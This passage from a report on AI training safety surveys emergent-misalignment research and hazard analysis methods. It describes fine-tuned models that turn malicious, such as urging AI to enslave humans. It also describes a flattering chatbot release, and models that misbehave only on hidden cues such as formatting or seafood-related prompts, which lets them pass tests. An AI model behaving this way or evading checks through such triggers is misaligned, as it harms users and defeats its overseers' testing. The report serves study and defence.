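| 40 | 99.1% |

Each answer adds the same 0.69 to the log-odds, despite the jump between 30 and 40 answers, so the answers accumulate without interacting with each other. Fine-tuning does interact with pretraining. If pretraining had included nothing about the character, every ratio would be 1 and the same answers would not change the odds.

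Real fine-tuning doesn't follow these rules exactly, and facts about one person are not independent clues. A direct test would train models on different numbers of facts and include a model that had never read about the person.

### Ordinary data with a slant

A separate team ran an experiment that is closer to what companies do. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers leaned right, one leaned left and one was balanced. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians.

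A language model then scored the retrained models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a political scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning data had moved the model 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning data had moved it 0.17 to the left. Scores on neutral questions, such as those about jigsaw puzzles, barely changed. The balanced data also moved the model somewhat to the right, so the slant did not cause all of the rightward movement. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, the shifts were in the same directions but small.

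Some of the answers were extreme. The right-leaning model scored 0.28 for extremity on prompts that invited hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model. But its score also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views. Part of the change was therefore a general loosening of restraint, which a conservative character would not explain.

Data resembling real business use had nearly as much effect. Training on 62 questions about practical finance produced about three quarters of the shift, and 50 questions about workplace policy produced 90% of the left-leaning shift. Tone alone could also have an effect. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine and trained a model on it. The model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

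In the political datasets, each answer leans slightly in the same direction, so the results could simply come from these leanings adding up. The Hitler experiment is different because a taste in music or food has no political direction until something connects it to a person.

### The same code in a different context

Evans's team had started with harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for or pointed out. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the original model never gave misaligned answers, but the retrained model did so 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting a hitman to an unhappy spouse. The researchers call it emergent misalignment when training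 on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

Three controls help to isolate the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which obeyed bad instructions but were not malicious unprompted. The broad misalignment also mostly disappeared when the training answers contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security.

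Insecure code is itself harmful, since someone who unknowingly uses it can be hacked, and any competent reviewer would remove it from the data. The experiment therefore shows that what a model learns from a text depends on the context, not that harmless examples can combine to produce harmful behaviour. An assistant that slips flaws into a beginner's program is acting maliciously, but it is being helpful if it supplies them for a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of the messages.

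The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which fits this reading. Evans thinks a model may need to represent why the code is bad before training on it can change the model's wider behaviour. However, other narrow datasets do misalign small models, and he says part of the variation remains unexplained.

The teaching request may also hide some of the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation prompting, a similar technique in which the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as wanted. The resulting models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt. Evans says the same caveat applies to the teaching control.

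Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it does not require post-training. Because the model answered every question with code, they had to embed the questions in a small web application, which makes it harder to distinguish a misaligned answer from insecure code. Still, the result suggests that pretraining already gives a model what it needs to produce a malicious assistant.

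### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research on how they might deceive people. Few of these documents are harmful to read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents affect a model's behaviour when it is told to act as an AI assistant. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI between them.

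The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two models received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios, some based on articles and podcasts and others on textbooks. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action before post-training.

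| Text about AI in pretraining | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents around the article scenarios, so the model could have learned answers to those questions. This cannot explain why the good examples helped, since they helped about as much in the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents. It could explain the harm from the bad examples, which raised the rate only in the article scenarios.

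Much of the benefit of the extra good examples survived post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, including many safety examples. When then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of article scenarios, and the model with extra good examples did so in 9%. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, so about 70% of it remained, or nearly 80% in log-odds. This comparison is rough because the earlier test did not include the instruction.

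The model with extra bad examples started out more misaligned than the ordinary one but ended up less so, which suggests that the effect of post-training depended on the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But they trained each model only once, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

Developers may be able to get the benefit without training a model from scratch. A model that received the good examples only in an extra 1% of training at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one that had received them throughout. Average performance on seven standard benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. These results come from small models choosing between two written options. It is unknown whether the effect holds for larger models that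 carry out long tasks, or after extensive reinforcement learning.

### A character, or overlapping features?

Evans favours an explanation based on the model's character, or persona. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but kind otherwise would be an odd character, and hardly any text describes one. A generally malicious character is more familiar and fits the training data equally well.

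In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match a recognisable topic or tone. One feature was most active on pretraining text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice sometimes wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" before they answered.

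Later work on open models found similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised one model's rate of misaligned answers to 62% by strengthening a single feature, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35%. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features linked to giving answers and advice seem to protect against misalignment but do little to cause it.

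*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) also provides evidence that the broad change is easier to learn. A model can learn the narrow bad behaviour alone if training penalises changes elsewhere, but the general version fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance.

The rival explanation attributes emergent misalignment to overlap between a model's features rather than to a character. Models represent more features than they have room to keep fully separate, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If the feature for insecure code lies close to features for toxic content, training on the code will strengthen both. Minegishi and colleagues proposed this account in 2026 and, according to Vetter and colleagues, found that data whose features lie close to toxic ones are especially likely to cause emergent misalignment.

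In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found related evidence in small fine-tuned models. The more a model's internal activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions, the more similarly training shifted its activity on both. Overlap with random directions predicted almost none of this similarity. The format of a question also matters, which fits this account better than it fits a change of character. Betley and colleagues found that asking for an answer as a Python string raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model they had trained on insecure code.

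Some results fit one explanation better than the other. A model that has taken on Hitler's character would naturally give the right name for his mother, but it is hard to see how overlap with a few of his musical and culinary tastes would produce that answer. But Graham and colleagues found that models trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often in questions about physical directions. Right-coded choices rose from 47% to about 54%, and left-leaning training reduced them to about 41%. A conservative character would have no political reason to prefer these directions, so this looks like a spillover between associated words.

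Another finding fits both accounts. In their goblin experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the effects of training under a persona far from the default tend to stay contained. They also tested what happens when a persona is moved closer to the default. They trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a persona prompt as it would have answered without one, then taught it bad behaviour under that prompt. The behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For cheating on code under a playful mentor's prompt, the gap between that prompt and others fell from 18.5 percentage points to zero. The character account predicts this, but the first stage of training probably also made the model's internal activity more similar with and without the persona prompt.

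The spread follows a fairly regular pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. On a scale similar to log-odds, the rate in the new subject rose in a straight line with the rate in the training subject, and roughly the same line fit all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line. Training only the last three layers made the line less steep for unsafe advice, so less of it spread. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

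The two explanations are compatible, since a character inside a model would presumably consist of features that tend to be active together, but neither is complete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The meaning of the text was therefore not enough by itself. The question-and-answer form may matter because it presents the villain's words as the assistant's own, or the cause may be how language models phrase things.

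### Filtering one example at a time

All the datasets that Graham and colleagues built passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. A stricter check of the same kind would not help much. In the worked example, each answer only doubles the odds of the harmful character, so a filter would have to reject everything that a bad person is twice as likely to say as an ordinary assistant, including a lot of innocent text.

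Reviewing the examples together is more promising. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans, writes that the Hitler data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Evans is less sure, and says a person who looked at several of the answers might well guess who they describe. Developers could ask a reviewer, or another language model, what sort of person would give all of these answers. This would work less well for an obscure figure, or for a slant not associated with any particular person.

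A small trial before training can also give some warning. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's prompt and asked it about other subjects. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as they did after training, though the shift was much smaller and sometimes absent. The same trial with insecure code showed no broad misalignment, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the best-known case. Monitoring internal features may be more sensitive. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioural tests found nothing wrong, but they already knew which feature to watch.

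Diluting suspect data with ordinary data can make the problem harder to find. In one version of the Hitler experiment, the facts made up 3% of the data and had slightly different formatting from the rest. The model took on the persona when a question used that formatting and otherwise behaved normally. In another of the team's experiments, the training data consisted of normal recipes, except that a small share, all for seafood dishes, contained a harmful ingredient. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Tests after training should therefore include questions that resemble each part of the training data, however small.

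Removing text can still help if a developer removes a whole subject. In the pretraining experiment, filtering out most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining documents, and adding good examples without removing anything worked much better. However, Tice and colleagues report that those examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when it was later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

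## Hazard analysis from engineering, applied to a training pipeline

A reviewer could correctly approve every one of the 90 answers in the Hitler experiment. Safety engineers have long faced a similar problem with machines that crash even though every part works. They developed methods to look for such accidents in advance, and a few researchers have tried these methods on machine learning.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. It disappeared during its descent in 1999, although no part of it had broken. Its engines slowed its fall, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had it start early to even out the load on the processor.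 As Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are bound to have accidents because of how their parts interact. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory, which rests on two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot observe directly, for example through shared connections or feedback loops. Coupling is tight when each step must follow the last without delay and there is little slack, so failures spread before anyone can contain them. In a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such an accident normal, even if it is rare, because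 it follows from the system's structure.

The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by responding as their training required. More than half of the reactor core melted.

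Training a chatbot involves complex interactions. One set of weights serves every prompt, a model's answers may later become training data, and developers judge the result through indirect measures such as test scores. But the coupling is fairly loose before launch, because a developer can pause training or delay a release. Perrow's chart puts research and development firms among the complex but loosely coupled systems. Coupling tightens at launch, when many people get the same model almost at once. His theory therefore gives good reason to expect surprises from training, but weaker reason to think they must reach users.

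Perrow does not count the Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. If OpenAI's managers overruled their own testers on the April 2025 release, as the New York Times reported, that release resembles these cases more than it resembles Three Mile Island.

### Safety as a problem of control

Perrow's accidents begin with failures, however small, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without any. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a whole system's behaviour within limits. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), she calls for engineers to shift their attention from preventing failures to enforcing these limits.

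If every airline chose the best schedule for itself, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at five o'clock. This would be dangerous even if each aircraft were in perfect working order. Keeping aircraft a safe distance apart depends on where all of them are, so somebody has to control the traffic as a whole.

The handbook also sets out when engineers can safely analyse parts one at a time and combine the results. The parts must work independently and behave the same alone as they do together. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to study their interactions in pairs. Training often breaks these conditions. Distillation from the same teacher improved one student model and harmed a copy that had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's goblins may have spread through reused answers. A developer who tests each change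 separately is relying on assumptions that would be unsafe by the handbook's standards, even for much simpler machines.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns Leveson's model into a procedure that engineers can start before they have built anything.

1. Define losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people involved refuse to accept, such as an injury or damage to a company's reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. A broken brake is only a possible cause of that hazard. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the aircraft must keep its distance.
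2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of controllers, the commands they give, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. Each has rules for making decisions and a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
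4. Build loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe command might not take effect.

An aircraft's automatic brakes illustrate the third step. They can create a hazard by failing to engage after landing, engaging during a normal takeoff, engaging too late after touchdown, or releasing before the aircraft has slowed down. Analysts must state the context, because braking is necessary on landing but dangerous during takeoff. These are examples of four categories, which Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. They count an excessive or insufficient command as one given wrongly.

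In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from the unsafe action. The brakes might fail to engage because the controller falsely believes the aircraft is still in the air. On a wet runway the wheels can slide without turning, so the sensors accurately report a low wheel speed and the controller does not detect the touchdown. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander's crash in the same terms: misleading feedback caused a false belief, which caused an unsafe command.

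### A chatbot update worked through

Suppose a company plans an update that adds a reward based on user ratings and improves the chatbot's memory of each user. The release team is the controller. It sets the weight of each reward and decides whether to launch or withdraw a version. Its feedback consists of test scores, reports from expert testers and users' ratings.

The losses to prevent are harm to a user and lasting damage to public trust. Three hazards could lead to them:

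- H1: the public chatbot encourages harmful plans or false beliefs more often than the company's limit allows.
- H2: it does so for one group of users, even if the overall rate is within the limit.
- H3: a version with either fault stays in public use.

The table lists eight unsafe actions by the release team.

| Type | Unsafe action and its context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not restore the main reward's influence when a new reward has diluted it | H1 |
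| Not given | Does not block a launch when testers report odd behaviour that no test measures | H1 |
| Given wrongly | Raises the weight on ratings when some users reward harmful answers | H1, H2 |
| Given wrongly | Launches the update when nobody has tested the new rewards and memory together | H1, H2 |
| Badly timed | Changes the weights after the last safety test, so the results describe a different model | H1 |
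| Badly timed | Withdraws a faulty version long after credible reports of harm | H3 |
| Wrong duration | Ends a limited trial before users have had long conversations | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Keeps training on ratings after they have stopped reflecting users' interests | H1, H2 |

Reversing an entry gives the team a rule, such as not to launch until somebody has tested the new rewards and memory together. The analysis also accounts for interactions through the context stated in each entry. For example, raising the weight on ratings may be harmless if another reward strongly favours honesty, but very harmful otherwise.

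The launch in the fourth row can happen even if everyone does their job. The memory group must make the chatbot recall facts about users correctly. It tests the feature with last month's reward weights, and the feature works. The rewards group must predict users' ratings accurately and keep honest answers scoring above flattering ones. It tests with empty memories and meets both targets. The evaluation group must run a fixed set of questions and report the scores accurately. It does so, but the questions include no user histories so that results stay comparable from month to month. The trial correctly shows that users prefer the new version. The company's rule allows a launch if test scores hold steady and users prefer the update, and the release team follows the rule.

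With memory switched on, however, users reward flattery more, and the new weights amplify that preference. As in the earlier arithmetic, honest answers stay ahead of flattering ones with either change alone but fall behind with both. The company therefore releases a flattering chatbot even though every group and tool has met its specification. The diagram is missing a line, because the release team gets no feedback before launch about the two changes together.

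The fix is to give the evaluation group realistic user histories and have it test the merged model. The scenario also identifies two changes that may be worth training both separately and together.

Analysts also look for correct commands that don't take effect. For example, GRPO's rescaling can weaken an honesty reward even when the team has left its weight unchanged. The company could guard against this by measuring how much each reward contributes to the updates, as well as recording its weight.

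### What analysts have found in machine learning systems

The fullest published application is by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. They analysed a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin program, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

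Feedback between teams was often missing. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected and processed, and have no way to report problems back to that group. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of loss that traditional STPA, designed for systems with fixed abilities, does not usually consider. Retraining, updates or new uses can change what a system does faster than the company revises its safeguards. Both findings are relevant to chatbots that developers update every few weeks or months.

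The control diagrams also showed that a system's role can change without any change to its code. The sepsis warning is advice as long as doctors may ignore it, but if a hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls them. Examining the model alone would not reveal this change.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives an example from predictive policing. Developers can adjust a model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily may still use those outputs to make more arrests there. If the arrests become training data for the next model, the bias returns. A test of the model's outputs misses this loop because the loop also depends on what officers do with them.

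Another application is work by Elif Ayvali, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites as a demonstration of STPA on AI systems. But most studies of learning systems have covered only their operation after deployment, according to the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), even though the root cause of an accident may lie in the data or the training.

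It is harder to establish what other methods would have missed. The usual comparison is with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the functions of a system or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of image generators. FMEA could catch a broken filter or a mislabelled dataset, but it is less suited to the memory scenario above, in which no step fails. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against published research and with experts, which shows that the hazards are plausible but not that another method would have missed them.

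Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim, that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, they developed STPA, and some of the comparisons they rely on come from MIT workshops devoted to it. The claim is also about engineered systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

### Objections to the method

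Analysts can miss a hazard if their diagram leaves out a connection. Someone who drew OpenAI's Nerdy reward as affecting only Nerdy responses, and left out the reuse of answers as training data, would have found no path by which goblins could spread. Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually do little damage, because a command drawn as feedback will still be considered when analysts examine feedback. This doesn't help when the connection is missing from the diagram altogether. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. The structure should make analysts more consistent, but it can't reveal a connection that nobody in the company knows about.

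STPA also takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it needs experts and is poorly suited to rapid development, and proposes using language models to help. It is unclear whether AI companies use STPA. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 thought STPA and FMEA could be useful in principle, but that it was uncertain whether anyone had used them. Software engineers outside AI have been more receptive. A Google podcast discusses STPA for online services, and a conference talk published by USENIX (2025) urges engineers to anticipate incidents at the design stage, giving the example of a map that doesn't show a road is closed.

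STPA's results are qualitative, which is a serious limitation when small effects add up. An analyst could list all three pressures from the report's first worked example as possible causes without learning that any two of them would already break the 5% limit. Leveson and Thomas defend leaving out probabilities on the grounds that they suit parts that fail at random, and software and people do not. This defence is weaker for a language model, which draws its answers at random and so has failure rates that developers can measure. Developers still need to take those measurements, and STPA can help them decide what to measure.

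The worked example also benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows about the April 2025 update will think of flattery, memory and user ratings. Perrow describes the same problem in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas, then returned afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen.

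Leveson and Thomas have a partial answer. They report comparisons in which the analysts did not know an accident had occurred, and only those using STPA found its cause. A similar blind test would be valuable for AI training. Analysts could receive the plans for past updates, some harmful and some not, without knowing the outcomes. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as correct warnings, because a method that looks for worst cases will produce a frightening scenario for almost any update.

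The most important limitation is that STPA does not predict how the part of the diagram labelled "model" will generalise from its training data. An analyst could have diagrammed the insecure-code experiment perfectly and still had no reason to expect misbehaviour outside coding. Rismani and colleagues found that developers could choose the data and the design but had little insight into what the model learned, or control over it. *RL-STPA* (2026) also says that analysts must reinterpret STPA's steps for trained neural networks.

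A safety constraint doesn't require such a prediction, however. A company can decide that training on one subject must not make behaviour worse on others, and test for it. This works well for effects that researchers already know about. But few companies would have paid for the test before anyone had seen code training change a model's character, and a test can miss some models because they misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data.

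### Can a well-run organisation avoid such accidents?

Perrow is pessimistic about what good management can achieve. He thinks society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. Leveson is more hopeful. In Dobbe's summary of her lessons, systems tend to drift towards higher risk, but the drift is predictable, and good design can prevent it or monitoring can detect it.

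A third school, high reliability theory, emphasises training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. If it is right, complex and tightly coupled systems need not have the accidents that Perrow considers inevitable. In reply, Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Sagan found that high reliability theory fell short because training was ineffective, organisations often did not learn from accidents, and particular groups put their own interests ahead of safety. He also argued that backup systems can do more harm than good. However, this account comes from Perrow, a rival of the school, and Sagan went on to develop Perrow's theory further.

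Chatbot developers have an advantage over nuclear forces here, because they release new versions often and hear from many users within hours. The high reliability view is therefore fairly convincing for faults that users notice quickly, such as crude flattery. It is less convincing for harm to a small group, or harm that develops over months, because developers may have little experience to learn from.

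Perrow also identifies a dilemma about authority, because unexpected interactions call for decisions by the people closest to the details, while tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre. A chatbot company can largely avoid this by giving authority to different people before and after launch. Before launch, the only reason to hurry is commercial, so expert testers could have the power to stop a release. After launch, a central team could have the power to withdraw the chatbot immediately.

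## Training experiments that test combinations

Hazard analysis can suggest which training choices might combine badly, but a developer has to train models to find out whether they do. Ten on-or-off choices, such as whether to reward user ratings or include a certain set of conversations, make 1,024 combinations, and each may need its own training run. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that the largest models cost so much that developers can train them only once. Developers therefore have to pick a few informative combinations to test, or find a cheaper test than a full training run.

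### Covering every pair in six runs

Software testers have the same problem, since a program with ten on-off settings also has 1,024 configurations. Many of them use a covering array, a list of tests that includes each of the four combinations of any two settings at least once: both off, both on, and either one on without the other. For ten settings, six tests are enough. The array below follows a construction in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011).

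| Run | Choices switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Every choice is off in the first run. Each choice is on in three of the last five runs, and no two choices are on in the same three. Any two groups of three runs out of five must overlap, so every pair of choices is on together in at least one run. Because the groups differ, each choice in a pair is also on without the other in at least one run.

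Adding more choices requires few extra runs. Seven runs cover every combination of settings for any two of 15 choices, and eight runs do the same for 35 choices. Testers have used a 13-run array to cover every combination for any three of ten choices, and Lawrence and colleagues list 12 runs as the minimum.

A covering array can reveal a harmful combination without identifying which choices are responsible. Suppose only run 2 produces a harmful model, and it does so because two choices are on together. The other runs rule out every pair except A with F, B with E, and C with D, so the developer needs further runs to find which of these is the cause. The array can also miss a harmful pair entirely. A and F are on together only in run 2, alongside B, C, D and E. If D is an honesty reward that suppresses the harm from A and F, all six models will pass, and the developer may later ship a model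 trained with A and F but without D.

### How many factors does a failure need?

Testing pairs of conditions is enough only if no failure needs more than two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, which covered 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

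The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this pattern the interaction rule. It advises testing all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, though its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

The rule probably doesn't transfer well to trained models. A programmer writes explicit conditions, each of which usually involves only a few settings. Training choices all act on the same weights, so many of them can contribute a little to the same behaviour. Suppose each of ten choices multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.6, starting from a rate of 1%. Any three together give 4.0%, any four give 6.2%, and all ten give 52.6%. If the limit is 5%, it takes at least four choices to exceed it, even though no two of them interact on the log-odds scale.

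Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. This could limit its use in training, where the order of the stages matters. They assume in their estimates that each setting has a small number of values, but a reward can have any weight. In the earlier example of the flattering chatbot, the model's preference flipped when the weight on user ratings passed 0.4, so a test using only weights of 0 and 0.3 would have missed the change.

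A covering array is still a sensible first screen for a severe failure, which would show up in a single run. It is much less useful for a behaviour whose rate rises from 3% to 6%, because a change of that size can't be distinguished from noise in a single comparison.

### Measuring one pair

Studying behaviour that varies by degree requires factorial experiments, which change several choices at once and compare average results. NIST (2016) explains in a set of slides that a covering array includes each combination at least once, while the arrays traditionally used in experimental design include each one equally often. The equal counts make the averages comparable.

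The smallest factorial experiment has two choices and four training runs. With the rates from the report's first worked example, it looks like this:

| | Without the second pressure | With the second pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first pressure | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| With the first pressure | 4.8% | 20.2% |

The interaction contrast is again 11.6 percentage points. Suppose the developer tests each model on 500 prompts. A measured rate p then has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/500. The four variances add up, even for the two 4.8% rates, which the contrast subtracts, so the standard error is

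√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.048 × 0.952 + 0.202 × 0.798) / 500] = 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 16 points, which is clear evidence that the combined rate exceeds what the separate rises would give.

The same data give only an imprecise estimate of the contrast in log-odds, where the true value is zero. The standard error is 0.55, so the experiment couldn't rule out that one pressure nearly triples the other's effect on the odds, or cuts it to about a third. Two thirds of the variance comes from the model with neither pressure, because it should misbehave only about five times in 500 prompts. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 prompts per model. A developer could therefore learn that the combination is unsafe to release well before learning how the pressures combined.

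### Variation between training runs

The figure of 2.3 points accounts only for random variation in the four models' answers. It doesn't include variation between training runs, though repeating the same recipe produces a somewhat different model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed.

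Much smaller variation would still spoil the two-by-two experiment. If repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the contrast would double to 4.6 points. Testing each model on 5,000 prompts instead of 500 would reduce it only to 4.1. Training three models for each combination and testing each on 500 prompts would reduce it to 2.7 and use less than a third as many test prompts.

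Extra training runs are expensive, so researchers often skip them. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer without making them less helpful, did not retrain every model with several seeds because doing so was too expensive. It instead drew five sets of answers from each of two fixed models, and acknowledged that this does not capture variation between training runs.

### Ten pairs in sixteen runs

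Five training choices, each either on or off, make 32 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of them. One standard half consists of the 16 combinations with an odd number of choices switched on: five with one choice on, ten with three, and one with all five.

To estimate the effect of A, the developer subtracts the average of the eight runs without A from the average of the eight runs with it. Each of the other choices is on in half of the runs in each group, so its effect cancels out. To estimate the interaction between A and B, the developer subtracts the average of the eight runs where A and B have different settings from the average of the eight where they have the same setting, then doubles the result. The same 16 runs give estimates of the average effect of each of the five choices, called its main effect, and of all ten pairwise interactions.

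A more obvious plan also takes 16 runs: one with all five choices off, five with a single choice on, and ten with a pair on. The estimate of each interaction then uses four runs instead of all 16, so its standard error is twice as large. But this plan measures each pair directly, while the fractional design has to assume that interactions among three or more choices are negligible.

The assumption matters a great deal for harmful behaviour. Suppose A, B and C together produce a harmful answer 40% of the time, no combination lacking any of them ever does, and D and E have no effect. Only two of the 16 runs include all of A, B and C, one with D and E both off and the other with both on. The analysis will therefore show a false interaction between D and E, exactly as large as the one between A and B. Repeating all 16 runs would only make the false result look more certain. Statisticians call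 this mixing of effects aliasing. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) notes that some aliasing is unavoidable in any fractional design that allows for every possible interaction. Training a few of the missing combinations, in this case D and E together without A, B or C, would expose the error.

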